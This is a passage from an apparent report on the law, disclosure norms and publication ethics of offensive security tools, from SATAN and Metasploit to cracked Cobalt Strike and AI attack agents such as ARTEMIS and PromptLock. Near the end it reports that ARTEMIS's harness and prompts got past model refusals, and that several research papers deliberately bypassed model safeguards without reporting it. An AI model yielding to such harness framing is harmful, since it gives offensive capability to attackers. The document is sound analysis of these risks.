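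Microsoft's claims included violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and of section 1201, which bans tools for defeating digital locks. The stolen keys made this an easier case than one about an attack framework would be. They resemble the "password or similar information" that the CFAA expressly covers, and a supplier of stolen keys has difficulty showing a legitimate use for them. A harness that asks users to enter their own keys avoids this problem.

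### AI-made malware, and the Justice Department's line on code

The clearest conviction over malware made with generative AI comes from Japan. Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki with no background in IT, asked several chatbots for pieces of a program that would encrypt files and demand payment, without saying why he wanted it. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Nobody had reported any damage from the program.

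Japan makes it a crime to create a computer virus without a legitimate reason, so Hayashi could be convicted just for making the program. In the United States, the same conduct would be hard to charge unless the maker had tried to use the program or had agreed with someone else to use it. Hayashi's use of a chatbot to generate the code made no difference to his guilt, and mattered mainly because he probably couldn't have written the program without it.

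American policy on software developers meanwhile became more lenient, at least in tone. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency conference that "merely writing code, without ill intent, is not a crime". Earlier that month, a Manhattan jury had convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but had failed to agree on money-laundering and sanctions charges. Storm was a developer of Tornado Cash, a mixer that obscures where cryptocurrency has come from and that thieves had used heavily. Park and Albert had been getting questions about developers' liability since Dutch police arrested another Tornado Cash developer in 2022.

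Galeotti's remarks offer developers of attack tools less reassurance than they might seem to. He was addressing an industry that the administration wanted to encourage, and he spoke mainly about financial software. According to the government, every defendant convicted over the six tools above had the ill intent that he made an exception for, so the speech would not have changed any of their cases. It also does not bind prosecutors as a statute would.

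No prosecution of an AI attack framework's developer appears to be public as of early December 2026. If one comes, it will probably resemble the RAT cases, with investigators looking first at the project's chat server and the developer's private messages. ARTEX's developer gave the software away, so there are no sales records like those that hurt Grubbs. Without messages showing that the developer helped with a particular intrusion, prosecutors would have to rely on the tool's features and general reports of misuse, and no conviction in this section rests on those alone.

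## How Metasploit, Cobalt Strike and similar tools gained acceptance

Metasploit, the best-known free hacking toolkit, can log a person's keystrokes and switch on their webcam. So could Blackshades and NanoCore, two programs whose sellers went to prison. HD Moore, who created Metasploit, became chief security officer of the company that bought it in 2009. Because the features are so similar, the different outcomes probably depended on what the makers did and whom they dealt with. Attitudes also changed over time, as many security professionals disliked tools like Metasploit at first.

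### SATAN

In the early 1990s, system administrators had few ways of learning how intruders got into networks. Dan Farmer, who worked on security at Sun Microsystems, and Wietse Venema, a Dutch programmer, wrote a paper in 1993 about breaking into one's own site to protect it. The paper mentioned a program they were developing, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks, or SATAN. They released it to the public on 5 April 1995.

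SATAN scanned a network for known weaknesses, reported them without exploiting them, and explained how to fix each one. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), Farmer and Venema called it a "two-edged sword". They said they also had more intrusive tools, but that releasing those to the world was not the project's goal. SATAN made available to anyone details that, The Independent reported, were already public but so scattered that in practice only dedicated administrators knew where to look.

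The pair also staggered the release. According to the schedule in Sun Managers' *Satan-where to find it*, selected expert sites got the program on 24 February and selected major sites on 15 March, when the public also got the documentation. Defenders therefore had three weeks to read about the program before strangers could use it against them. Silicon Graphics, a computer maker, sent its customers an advisory before the public release.

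Silicon Graphics was also Farmer's employer. The Los Angeles Times' *Author of Satan Computer Program Fired* reported that many security experts were outraged by the planned release and that the company had come under considerable pressure to discipline him. Farmer told Farrow (2014), in *Interview with Dan Farmer*, that he had warned his boss about the program before taking the job. A vice president and some lawyers then gave him a choice: release it only to the company's customers, turn it into a company product, drop it or leave. He left, and Sun rehired him within weeks on condition that he not use Sun's time or equipment to work on SATAN, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sun Hires Satan Software Designer* (1995).

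Critics of SATAN's release had predicted much worse than what happened. One compared the release to "randomly mailing automatic rifles" to people. But SATAN is weak evidence about later tools, because it only looked for flaws and did not exploit them.

### Back Orifice

In August 1998 a hacker group called the Cult of the Dead Cow released Back Orifice, a tool for remotely controlling Windows 95 and 98 computers. Its name was a joke about Microsoft's BackOffice products. Users could copy files, read stored passwords, log keystrokes and capture the screen. The group's announcement, *Running a Microsoft Operating System on a Network?*, gives technical support and employee monitoring as the main legitimate uses. It also advertises that the program stays off the list of running tasks, and that a user can attach it to another program, which installs Back Orifice and then runs normally. The Cult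 of the Dead Cow (1998) counted at least 35,000 downloads in the first five days.

Back Orifice used documented Windows functions and did not exploit any bug. The group complained that Windows itself was badly designed, for example because it made stored passwords so easy to retrieve. Microsoft (1998) replied that the program exposed no security problem, since a user would have to install it or be tricked into doing so. That was true, but tricking people into running programs was not hard, and Back Orifice made it easier because it could be hidden inside other software. Security companies treated the program as a threat. ISS X-Force's *Cult of the Dead Cow Back Orifice Backdoor* (1998) told administrators that it left traces and that they could detect and remove it.

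The group announced a new version the following year. In an interview that Microsoft (1999) published, Jason Garms, who managed the company's security response team, said the earlier tool had no legitimate purpose. He conceded that it did little that ordinary remote-control software could not, but said it differed in hiding from the user, and that "the only explanation for that capability is the intent of harming users".

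American prosecutors later made a similar argument about stealth in their case against Colton Grubbs, who had advertised that victims would not notice LuminosityLink. As a general rule, though, Garms's argument would also condemn legitimate red-team tools, because red teams have to hide too. Stealth is better evidence of bad intent when the maker's claimed use does not need it. A support technician has no reason to hide software inside a game to get it onto a colleague's computer, so the group's account of Back Orifice was weak. In its favour, the group gave the program away and so had no paying customers to help with break-ins. Back Orifice became famous but never became a standard tool for testers.

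### Metasploit

In 2003 Moore was a penetration tester at a small security firm in Texas. Testers often have to run an exploit to convince a client that a flaw matters, but the exploits available online were hard to adapt and might contain malware. Moore collected and rewrote exploits and put them in a single program, Metasploit. *Metasploit and Money* (Moore, 2010) dates version 1.0, which had 11 exploits, to October 2003 and version 2.0 to April 2004. He published the source code so that testers could check it before running it on a client's network.

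Most exploits at the time came with one or two payloads built in. The second version of Metasploit let a user combine exploits and payloads freely. It also varied the resulting code each time, which made it hard for security products to recognise. This saved both testers and criminals a great deal of work.

Moore gave Rhysider, who hosts the podcast *Darknet Diaries*, his side of how people reacted to Metasploit. His employer feared liability if somebody used a published exploit in a crime, and its clients, mostly credit unions, were conservative. Many professionals dismissed Metasploit as a toy for "script kiddies", meaning novices who run other people's tools. Criminals who traded exploits privately resented seeing them given away, and some attacked his website and emailed his boss to demand his firing. Software companies objected to exploits for their own products. Moore says that Microsoft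 threatened to end its partnership with his firm unless the firm got rid of him. *Microsoft tried to get me fired weekly*, published by runZero, a company Moore later founded, also gives his side and describes weekly calls.

Some of the objections were reasonable. Moore says the first Windows shellcode Metasploit published, the small code an exploit runs on its target, ended up almost immediately in Blaster, a worm that spread across the internet in 2003.

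Moore argued that secrecy mainly hurt the people running the software. Criminals might already know about a flaw, and the vendor certainly did once someone had reported it. But the owner of a vulnerable server needed an exploit to test whether a patch had worked, or whether an expensive security product would stop the attack. This argument works best for flaws that already have a fix. It is less persuasive for the new browser flaws that Moore and his friends, having lost patience with the vendors, later published every day for a month.

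Moore did set some limits. Metasploit's most powerful payload, Meterpreter, gives the operator almost complete control of a machine, and he admits that it came very close to malware. But it ran only in memory and never installed itself on the disk. When an exploit had to weaken a system, such as by adding a user account, the developers documented the change and wrote modules to undo it. Moore calls this boundary practical rather than ethical, since no client would want a test that left its machines less secure. It also separated Metasploit from the remote access tools in the court cases, whose buyers wanted to stay on their victims' computers for months.

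He did much less to keep criminals away. He never vetted users, and he says it didn't occur to him to add a warning about unauthorised use. He compares himself to someone who leaves free cookies in the street, where a criminal happens to eat one. Rhysider contrasted him with the developer known as Iserdo, who went to prison for writing the Butterfly botnet software. Iserdo hadn't attacked anyone with it either, but the court found that he had knowingly supplied criminals.

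Moore still expected trouble. For six or seven years his wife kept cash in a separate account for bail and a lawyer. He told Rhysider that the way to stay out of prison was to work openly and attract as much attention as possible, so he gave talks about Metasploit at every conference he could. By his account, it had tens of thousands of users early on and some 200 developers. He thought this would make it harder for a prosecutor to call it a tool for criminals. British prosecutors' guidance supports his reasoning, since it favours tools with wide legitimate use.

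Professionals took three or four years to accept Metasploit. Even then, Moore said in Computerworld's *The mind of HD Moore* that he was wary of recommending it for use inside companies, since an employer might have rules against such programs. Teachers added Metasploit to their courses, and some professional certifications came to require it.

In October 2009 Rapid7, a company that sold a vulnerability scanner, bought the project's domain names, trademarks and copyrights. In the announcement (Rapid7, 2009), Moore promised that Metasploit would stay open source under the same licence. The purchase made commercial sense because customers could use the scanner to find possible flaws and Metasploit to confirm which were real. Some contributors disliked working for a corporation's benefit, but more people joined than left. Rapid7 (2014) acknowledged that the early scepticism had been fair and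 reported that a "small army" of volunteers was still working alongside its paid engineers.

After the sale, complaints about Metasploit went to an established company with lawyers and corporate customers, rather than to an employee who worked on it as a hobby. Criminals could still download the code as easily as before. Moore had released it in 2008 under a BSD licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it.

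### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Raphael Mudge, an American programmer, released Cobalt Strike in 2012 through his company, Strategic Cyber. It is used mainly after a break-in. Its implant, Beacon, runs on the compromised machine and takes instructions from the operator's command and control server, so the operator can study the network, gain higher privileges and move to other machines. Red teams use Cobalt Strike to imitate a patient intruder. A licence cost about $3,500 per user per year, roughly a hundred times the price of NanoCore or LuminosityLink.

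Criminals liked Cobalt Strike for much the same reasons as testers did. According to Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023), it let them deploy ransomware faster once inside a network. Cybersecurity Dive adds that it helps them evade detection, and that defenders can struggle to tell a criminal's copy from an approved tester's. By 2023, Microsoft had linked ransomware associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. Microsoft also attributed attacks on Costa Rica's government and Ireland's health service to cracked copies, and said hackers had used them over two years to try to infect roughly 1.5 million devices.

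Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, vets its customers, who must comply with usage restrictions and export controls. Most criminals could avoid this vetting by using "cracked" copies, which were older versions with their licence controls disabled. These copies circulated on file-sharing sites, social media and criminal markets. Vetting limits who can get the software from the vendor, but it can't stop a single leaked copy from being shared widely.

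Strategic Cyber had already tried another approach, which was to help people detect its own product. Cobalt Strike's command and control server put a stray space in its replies to web requests, which made it recognisable from outside. The company removed the space in January 2019 and a month later published several other techniques for finding Cobalt Strike servers, as Recorded Future describes. This was unusual for a vendor whose customers buy the product partly for its stealth. It probably harmed paying customers little, since they could update, whereas many pirates were stuck with old versions that still sent the space.

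On 31 March 2023, Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, which hospitals and other health bodies use to share information about threats, obtained an order from a federal court in New York. Their suit was against 16 unidentified defendants. SecurityWeek's *Technical, Legal Action Taken to Prevent Abuse of Cobalt Strike, Microsoft Software* lists them as members of the Conti, LockBit and BlackCat ransomware groups and the Evil Corp crime group, along with brokers who sell access to other people's networks. The grounds included copyright, because the criminals had altered Fortra's program and misused Microsoft's code.

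Nobody expected the defendants to appear in court, but the order let the plaintiffs seize domain names that criminals were using to store and share malicious versions of Cobalt Strike, according to Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023). It also let them notify internet providers and national response teams, who helped take servers offline. The action covered only cracked copies and compromised Microsoft software, and did not affect licensed users.

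Microsoft, which in 1999 had treated stealth as proof of malice, was now suing alongside Fortra, the maker of a remote-control tool that customers valued for avoiding detection. Fortra could claim copyright infringement because it had never permitted the copying. Rapid7 could hardly make that claim against a criminal who downloaded Metasploit, because Metasploit's BSD licence permits copying.

In 2024, a three-year police investigation called Morpheus ended in a week of coordinated action against servers running unlicensed versions of Cobalt Strike. The UK's National Crime Agency led the investigation, with help from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and Poland. Investigators flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries, and service providers took down 593 of them. According to Europol's figures in ITPro's *Hundreds of Cobalt Strike servers have been taken offline*,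 participants had shared almost 1.2 million pieces of technical evidence for recognising the attackers.

In March 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike in the wild had fallen by 80% in two years. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* also reports that Fortra and its partners had seized more than 200 domains. Servers running unauthorised copies stayed online for less than a week after detection in the United States, and less than two weeks worldwide.

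The 80% figure is harder to interpret than the number of seized domains. ITPro's *Cobalt Strike abusers have been dealt a hammer blow* reports it as a fall in the number of unauthorised copies that Fortra observes each day, without giving a starting number. Fortra can only count servers it recognises, so the count falls when criminals hide better as well as when they give up. Faster takedowns still benefit potential victims, but they lower the daily count even if criminals set up as many servers as before, because each one is visible for fewer days.

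Bob Erdman, a Fortra executive, told ITPro that criminals had changed their methods, as the company had expected. He thought some would move their servers to countries where the police and Fortra have less reach, and others would switch to different command and control software. The fall is therefore reasonable evidence that pirating Cobalt Strike became harder, but it is not a good measure of how many intrusions took place.

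### Brute Ratel and Shellter

Brute Ratel, one of the alternatives, is a command and control tool designed to avoid detection. Chetan Nayak, a former red-team specialist at large security companies, began selling it in 2020 and checked that buyers were real businesses. In 2022, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a sample packaged in a way resembling the work of a Russian state hacking group. Nayak blamed a disgruntled employee of a customer. His payloads contained licence details, so he could trace the copy and revoke it. Former members of Conti reportedly set up fake American companies to pass his checks. Later that year a cracked version appeared on criminal forums, and Nayak could not stop people from using it by revoking licences.

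Shellter is a narrower tool that wraps a payload so that antivirus and similar products do not recognise it. Its developer sells the paid versions to red teams after a vetting process. In July 2025, Elastic Security Labs' *Taking SHELLTER* reported that criminals had been using the commercial version since April to deliver programs that steal passwords and other data. Elastic dated the abuse from licence information in the samples. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News (2025), the Shellter Project said that a company that had recently bought licences had leaked its copy. It added that its vetting had prevented any earlier incident of this kind since Shellter Pro Plus launched in February 2023.

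The Shellter Project called Elastic "reckless and unprofessional" for knowing about the abuse for several months without telling the developers, SecurityWeek reported. They had realised something was wrong when Elastic's products started detecting files made with Shellter Elite, and they postponed a new version to add protection. But they could identify the customer only after Elastic published its findings and gave them samples. Elastic replied that it had noticed the suspicious activity in mid-June and published about two weeks later.

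The Shellter Project's complaint has some merit. Only the vendor could match a licence to a customer and cut that customer off, and an early warning might have ended the leak sooner and kept the next version out of the criminals' hands. However, the custom of telling a vendor first developed for software flaws, where the vendor's users are at risk and only the vendor can write a patch. Here the people at risk had no connection to the Shellter Project, and Elastic could protect its own customers by improving detection. With advance notice, a company whose business is avoiding detection would also have learned how its product had been detected. Tom's Hardware observed that the only difference between Shellter's intended use and the criminals' use is that professionals have to ask permission first.

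Both vendors lost control of copies through customers who had passed their checks. Vetting still helped, because each vendor could compare a copy's licence mark with its list of buyers. A vendor that gives its software to anyone has neither. Companies that rent out AI models can also refuse a vetted customer's next request, which the seller of a downloaded program cannot do.

### Mimikatz

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in 2011 without any vetting. Someone who already controls a Windows machine can use it to extract the passwords of people who have logged in from the computer's memory. An intruder can then use an administrator's password to move through the rest of the network. Delpy had told Microsoft about the weakness, but the company did not consider it a real vulnerability because an attacker needed so much control beforehand. He wrote Mimikatz to show that it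 was one.

Benjamin Delpy at first kept the source code of Mimikatz to himself. According to Delpy, while he was at a conference in Moscow in 2012, he found a stranger at the laptop in his hotel room, and another man demanded a copy of the code. He then published it, reasoning that defenders should have it too. It became a standard tool for both penetration testers and intruders, and in 2017 the destructive NotPetya worm used code derived from it to spread inside companies.

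Delpy imposed almost none of the controls that Fortra or Nayak did, yet he probably got a more lasting result from the vendor he was trying to persuade. From 2013 Microsoft changed Windows to store fewer readable passwords in memory, and later added hardware protection for login secrets. A private report had not achieved this. Many organisations were slow to upgrade, though, and their networks remained vulnerable to a free, well-documented program. Nobody could run a campaign against Mimikatz like the one against cracked Cobalt Strike, because criminals who use Mimikatz are not infringing anyone's licence.

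### The absence of prosecutions

No government is publicly known to have charged any of these makers for distributing their tools. This is unsurprising for Farmer and Venema, since SATAN exploited nothing and most countries had no law against supplying hacking tools in 1995. Moore says that legal problems came up from time to time and that he mostly talked his way out of them. The next owner of Cobalt Strike after Mudge went to court as a plaintiff. Nayak and the developers of Shellter both responded to leaks by trying to cut off the customer responsible.

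The Cult of the Dead Cow and Delpy are the more informative examples because they gave powerful tools to everyone. In its announcement, the group made jokes, said little about legitimate uses and boasted that the program was hidden from users. A prosecutor could have made good use of this. But the United States had no general offence of supplying such tools, so the government would have needed evidence that the group meant to help with particular break-ins.

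Delpy was in France, which already had such an offence, with an exception for people with a legitimate motive. He had a good claim to that exception, because he had reported the weakness first and was trying to get it fixed. But the French security professional who lost his appeal in 2009 had also claimed a public-spirited motive. Delpy may have avoided prosecution partly because other professionals supported him and Microsoft eventually acted on his findings.

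The lack of prosecutions has several possible explanations. Prosecutors may have thought the makers had done nothing illegal, that they could not prove intent, or that a trial of a respected researcher would be unpopular. None of these reasons would bind a prosecutor in a later case. The British rule depends on whether a supplier believes criminal use is likely, so on a literal reading, makers who kept offering their tools after reports of abuse look vulnerable to prosecution. Moore knew about Blaster, and Delpy knew that intruders were using Mimikatz. British prosecutors would also have to weigh the thousands of testers who used Metasploit and Mimikatz lawfully, a record neither program had when it first appeared.

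## Disclosure norms, research ethics and code-hosting rules

Courts have ruled on only a few offensive tools. Researchers, software vendors, conference organisers and code-hosting sites make most publication decisions, and they usually follow rules that the security trade developed for itself. The most settled rule is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the vendor about a flaw first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

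### Coordinated disclosure

Suppose the researcher who found the CV-upload flaw learns that hundreds of other companies use the same recruitment software. Coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

1. The researcher confirms the flaw with a harmless proof of concept, ideally on their own copy of the software, and finds the vendor's security contact.
2. They send a private report that explains how to reproduce the flaw and gives the date on which they plan to publish.
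3. The vendor confirms the flaw, judges how serious it is and writes a fix. The flaw also gets a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities.
4. The vendor releases the fix with an advisory telling customers to install it, and normally credits the researcher.
5. The researcher publishes the technical details, sometimes straight away and sometimes after customers have had a few weeks to update. Whether to include a working exploit is a separate decision.

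If the vendor ignores the report, the researcher can ask a coordinator to step in, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which normally publishes 45 days after a report, whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Since 2021 it has held back the details for another 30 days if the vendor fixes the flaw in time. When criminals are already exploiting a flaw, Project Zero allows only seven days, because waiting longer would mainly leave victims unaware of the danger. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, allows 120 days.

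These deadlines are a compromise in an old dispute. The CERT Coordination Center opened in 1988, after Robert Morris's worm, and at first kept reports private until the vendor was ready. Researchers complained that this let vendors leave flaws unfixed. From 1993 many of them posted full details to a mailing list called Bugtraq, often with exploits, and vendors learned of the flaws at the same time as everyone else. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes this practice, known as full disclosure, as a way to force defenders to act. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, blamed published exploits for that year's worms and called the practice "information anarchy". A fixed deadline gives the vendor time to write a patch but limits how long it can ignore the problem. In 2010 Microsoft stopped using the term "responsible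 disclosure", which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible.

### Why the procedure fits attack agents badly

Someone who has written an attack agent has no obvious vendor to notify, because the agent looks for whatever flaws its target has. Happe and colleagues compare building one to teaching students penetration testing, and conclude that responsible disclosure is practically infeasible for the agent itself. No company can patch against the agent, so there is no date after which it becomes safe to publish.

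An attack agent can also become more dangerous after publication, because users can connect it to a better model, whereas a vulnerability usually becomes less dangerous as people install the fix. Happe and colleagues imagine a maker who builds in the best safeguards available, which a later model then gets around. They think it would be problematic to blame the maker for something nobody could reasonably have foreseen. That defence gets weaker every year, though, since anyone releasing an agent in late 2026 has seen models improve for more than three years.

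Happe and colleagues point out that a researcher has the same coordinated disclosure duties to the vendor whether a person or a model found the flaw. But the number of reports has become a problem. The cURL project, which maintains a networking tool used on billions of devices, stopped paying for bug reports in early 2026 after receiving many worthless AI-generated ones. The share of valid reports had fallen from about 15% over the long term to 5% in 2025. The quality then improved so much that the maintainers were spending several hours a day on good reports. Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025.

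Mozilla has paid staff who can handle some of this work. A 90-day deadline is much harder to meet for a few volunteers who receive dozens of valid reports at once, so a capable agent that is free to use can burden them even if every user discloses responsibly.

Happe and colleagues want toolmakers to publish a safety review with each agent. The review would list the actions the harness should refuse and those it can't prevent, and consider how others might modify the harness. They also want authors to test at least two models, so that readers can tell how much the harness contributes. This would help defenders judge the threat but would not give them anything to install.

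### The argument over publishing offensive tools

Between about 2019 and 2021, security professionals argued, mostly on Twitter and personal blogs, about whether testers should post their attack frameworks where anyone could download them. Few on either side doubted that testers needed such tools. Andrew Thompson of the security company FireEye, one of the best-known critics, objected to unrestricted release, not to the tools.

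The critics could cite a 2018 report by the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, which listed Mimikatz and PowerShell Empire, a free framework for controlling compromised Windows machines, among the public tools found in real intrusions. A criminal group that downloads a maintained framework saves months of development and gets documentation and updates. Each release also makes work for defenders, who have to learn to detect it, and many small organisations have nobody to do that. The tool's developer gains a reputation and perhaps a job, but bears none of these burdens.

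Supporters of publication answered that skilled attackers already had private tools, so withholding tools would mainly deprive defenders. A test with a weak tool can wrongly convince a company that it is safe. Once a tool is public, security companies can study it and write detection rules, and vendors sometimes act, as Microsoft did after Mimikatz. Free tools also let students and small firms learn skills that only large companies could otherwise afford to teach.

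The critics' best reply was that realistic testing does not require public release, because testers could share tools privately or buy them from vendors who check customers. Supporters said that private sharing favours large firms and that software sold only to vetted customers leaks anyway, as Shellter's did a few years later. But a leak usually comes later than a public release and reaches fewer people at first. The claim that criminals would write their own tools is true of the most capable groups but much less convincing for the rest.

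The case for publishing an offensive tool is strongest when the author also helps defenders. In December 2020 FireEye announced that intruders had stolen its private red-team tools, and it released several hundred rules for detecting them but not the tools themselves. This gave defenders much of the benefit that supporters claim for open release. But FireEye knew its tools well and had a strong reason to do the work, and most hobbyists have neither the time nor the obligation.

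PowerShell Empire's developers ended the project in 2019, saying it had achieved its aim of drawing attention to attacks using PowerShell, the scripting system built into Windows. Other people forked it and continued development. The wider argument produced no agreed rule. AI agents now supply much of the necessary understanding of networks, which weakens one of the supporters' arguments, that a framework is of limited use to someone who lacks it.

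### GitHub's rules

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts much of the world's open-source code, so its rules often determine whether a tool stays easy to find. In March 2021, attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through flaws that Microsoft had patched on 2 March. About a week after the patch, a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted proof-of-concept code on GitHub. GitHub removed it within hours, saying it concerned a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were actively exploiting.

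Many researchers were angry that a Microsoft subsidiary had deleted an exploit for a Microsoft product while hosting plenty of exploits for other companies' software. Marcus Hutchins, who had pleaded guilty over the Kronos malware two years earlier, defended the removal. He said that tens of thousands of servers were still unpatched, and that GitHub had also taken down exploits for products Microsoft didn't make. Nguyen had waited for the patch before publishing, as coordinated disclosure requires, but many customers had not yet installed it.

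Cybers Guards, a security news site, links the removal to the policy changes that GitHub proposed that April. GitHub acknowledged that its existing ban on "active malware and exploits" was too broad, and said that projects such as Metasploit and Mimikatz were welcome. It also said it did not want to judge the intentions behind dual-use projects. Many experts thought the first draft made things worse. GitHub revised it after a month of public comment and announced the result on 4 June in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021).

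GitHub's revised rule bans content that "directly supports unlawful active attack or malware campaigns that are causing technical harms". Its examples are using the site to deliver malicious programs or to manage command and control servers. The ban applies only if the content had no dual-use purpose, stated or implied, before the abuse began. Technical harm means overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. It is unclear whether "data loss" includes copying a company's files without deleting them, as many extortionists do.

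An attack framework offered for authorised testing will almost always escape this ban because it is dual-use by design. In "rare cases of very widespread abuse", GitHub may still restrict access to a specific copy to disrupt a continuing attack. The Hacker News (2021) reported that the company planned to put such content behind a login first and to disable or remove it only as a last resort, contacting the owner where possible.

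The Exchange code would probably still qualify for restriction under this exception, since mass exploitation was under way. The revision therefore narrowed GitHub's grounds for removal without ruling out the removal that had caused the complaints. Unlike a criminal court, GitHub looks mainly at current harm to victims rather than the developer's intent. An honest developer can therefore lose access because strangers abuse a project widely, and bad motives alone won't necessarily get a project removed.

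GitHub's ban already had its present wording in September 2021, when language models could not run attacks. The exception suits an exploit for one flaw, because restricting the exploit for a few weeks gives people time to patch. An AI framework has no such patch to wait for, so it is unclear when GitHub should lift the restriction. Acting against one copy also achieves little when other people have forked the project, as they had with ARTEX.

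In October 2026 GitHub removed the archive of vx-underground, a group that collects malware, its source code and papers about it. GitHub does not appear to have explained the decision publicly, so it is unclear which rule it applied. Criminals wrote much of what such archives contain, and many items never had a legitimate use. But the collection serves people who study malware, and GitHub says it supports posting malware for research. Unless a current attack was using the archive, neither the ban nor the exception seems to apply.

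### What AI researchers publish

Academic researchers have built many of the published AI attack agents. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Recognition Without Mitigation*, studied how these researchers write about the risks. The first version of the study covered 15 prototypes, and the papers describing 13 of them mentioned ethics. A wider 2026 version covered 54 papers published since 2023, 68% of which included a statement on ethics. The two samples differ too much to show a decline.

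For the larger review, researchers searched a database of academic publications, then followed citations of two early papers to find preprints. They included only papers that presented an agent, ran it and reported results. One researcher scored every paper on eleven points drawn from a standard report on research ethics and from conference rules, and the group used two language models to check the scoring. The scores are based on what each paper reported, so a team that took precautions without mentioning them would score badly.

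Of the papers, 57% acknowledged that criminals might use the work, but only 15% reported a concrete countermeasure, such as limiting access to the code or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. 91% described precautions for the experiment itself, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These precautions prevent accidents in the laboratory but don't stop someone from downloading the agent later and misusing it.

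| Release choice | Papers (of 54) |
|---|---|
| Published the source code | 21 |
| Published attack prompts but not the code | 6 |
| Withheld the code or limited access, citing security | 4 |
| Did not mention availability | 23 |

Teams that published code or prompts were more likely to discuss misuse than those that did not (70% against 44%), perhaps because they felt a greater need to justify themselves. One of the 54 papers reported a new software vulnerability, and its team told the vendor. Coordinated disclosure did not apply to the other 53.

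Withholding material can also be a weak precaution when the missing part is easy to reproduce. Richard Fang and colleagues at the University of Illinois reported in 2024 that an agent using GPT-4 could exploit 13 of 15 known vulnerabilities when given their public descriptions. OpenAI asked the researchers not to publish their prompts, and they agreed to share the prompts only on request. But the agent needed just 91 lines of code, and the paper described its design, so a competent programmer could probably have built something similar.

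Stanford's ARTEMIS agent had a more ambitious test and a more open release. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports how it was tested against ten professionals on a real university network of about 8,000 machines. The university's disclosure policy gave participants legal protection and banned destructive actions. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers worked with the IT staff to fix the flaws that participants and agents found.

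The better of two configurations of the AI agent ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and scored higher than nine of the ten professionals. Some versions cost $18 an hour to run, compared with $60 for a human tester. Lin and colleagues published the code to give defenders wider access to such tools. They had followed coordinated disclosure closely for each flaw, but coordinated disclosure does not cover whether to release the agent that found the flaws.

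Anyone who downloads the ARTEMIS code may also get past some of the underlying models' safeguards. Two existing agents, Claude Code and MAPTA, refused to do the test at all. ARTEMIS used the same models and met no refusals, which the researchers attributed to its harness and prompts. Happe and Cito found that nine papers in their review had deliberately bypassed such safeguards and that none reported telling the model's maker. They want researchers to report bypasses as they would report software flaws. Such reporting makes most sense for models offered as a service, which the maker can change for every user at once.

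Conferences have begun to demand more. For 2026, USENIX Security and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy required a separate ethics section, which only 37% of the reviewed papers had. USENIX also requires authors to describe their mitigations or list the remaining risks. Six leading conferences can reject papers that break their ethics rules. Happe and Cito doubt that these rules will change much, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any. But USENIX reviewers will at least see when authors admit that a risk remains, and can ask why they released the code anyway.

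### The ransomware prototype on VirusTotal

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered the first known AI-powered ransomware, which it called PromptLock. It had found the samples on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus programs and shares them with security companies. While running, PromptLock sent prompts to a freely downloadable OpenAI model, which wrote the attack code. ESET (2025) had not seen it in any real attack and thought it was a proof of concept or unfinished work.

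Researchers at New York University created PromptLock. In CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed 'PromptLock'*, lead author Md Raz said the team had uploaded the program during final testing. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, they had not clearly marked it as academic work. ESET updated its report on 3 September but maintained that the samples were the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

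*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) states that the team never deployed its ransomware outside controlled environments and released no usable samples. Yet uploading it to VirusTotal gave copies to people outside the team. The statement holds only because the program doesn't work outside the laboratory, as NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* explains. The team also withheld scripts and other material that it feared attackers could use, although the paper outlines the prompts.

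Raz called the discovery "a stroke of luck" because none of the major antivirus products had detected the program and the publicity got companies working on defences. The team could probably have achieved the same benefit without the false alarm by sending the samples to antivirus companies with an explanation. Those companies are the closest equivalent to a vendor when researchers build malware rather than find a flaw.

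### Whether the norms transfer to AI

In 2020, before language models could carry out attacks, Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* against borrowing publication norms from computer security. OpenAI had initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, and called its staged release an experiment in responsible disclosure. Its critics also used the language of computer security. Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model to show that a malicious person could easily do the same, and one of them contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the typical delay of about a month before a software flaw is disclosed.

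Shevlane and Dafoe compare how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain most if they have enough skill to use the knowledge but not enough to discover it themselves. Ready-made code also helps less skilled attackers. Defenders gain if publication leads to a fix that works and is easy to distribute.

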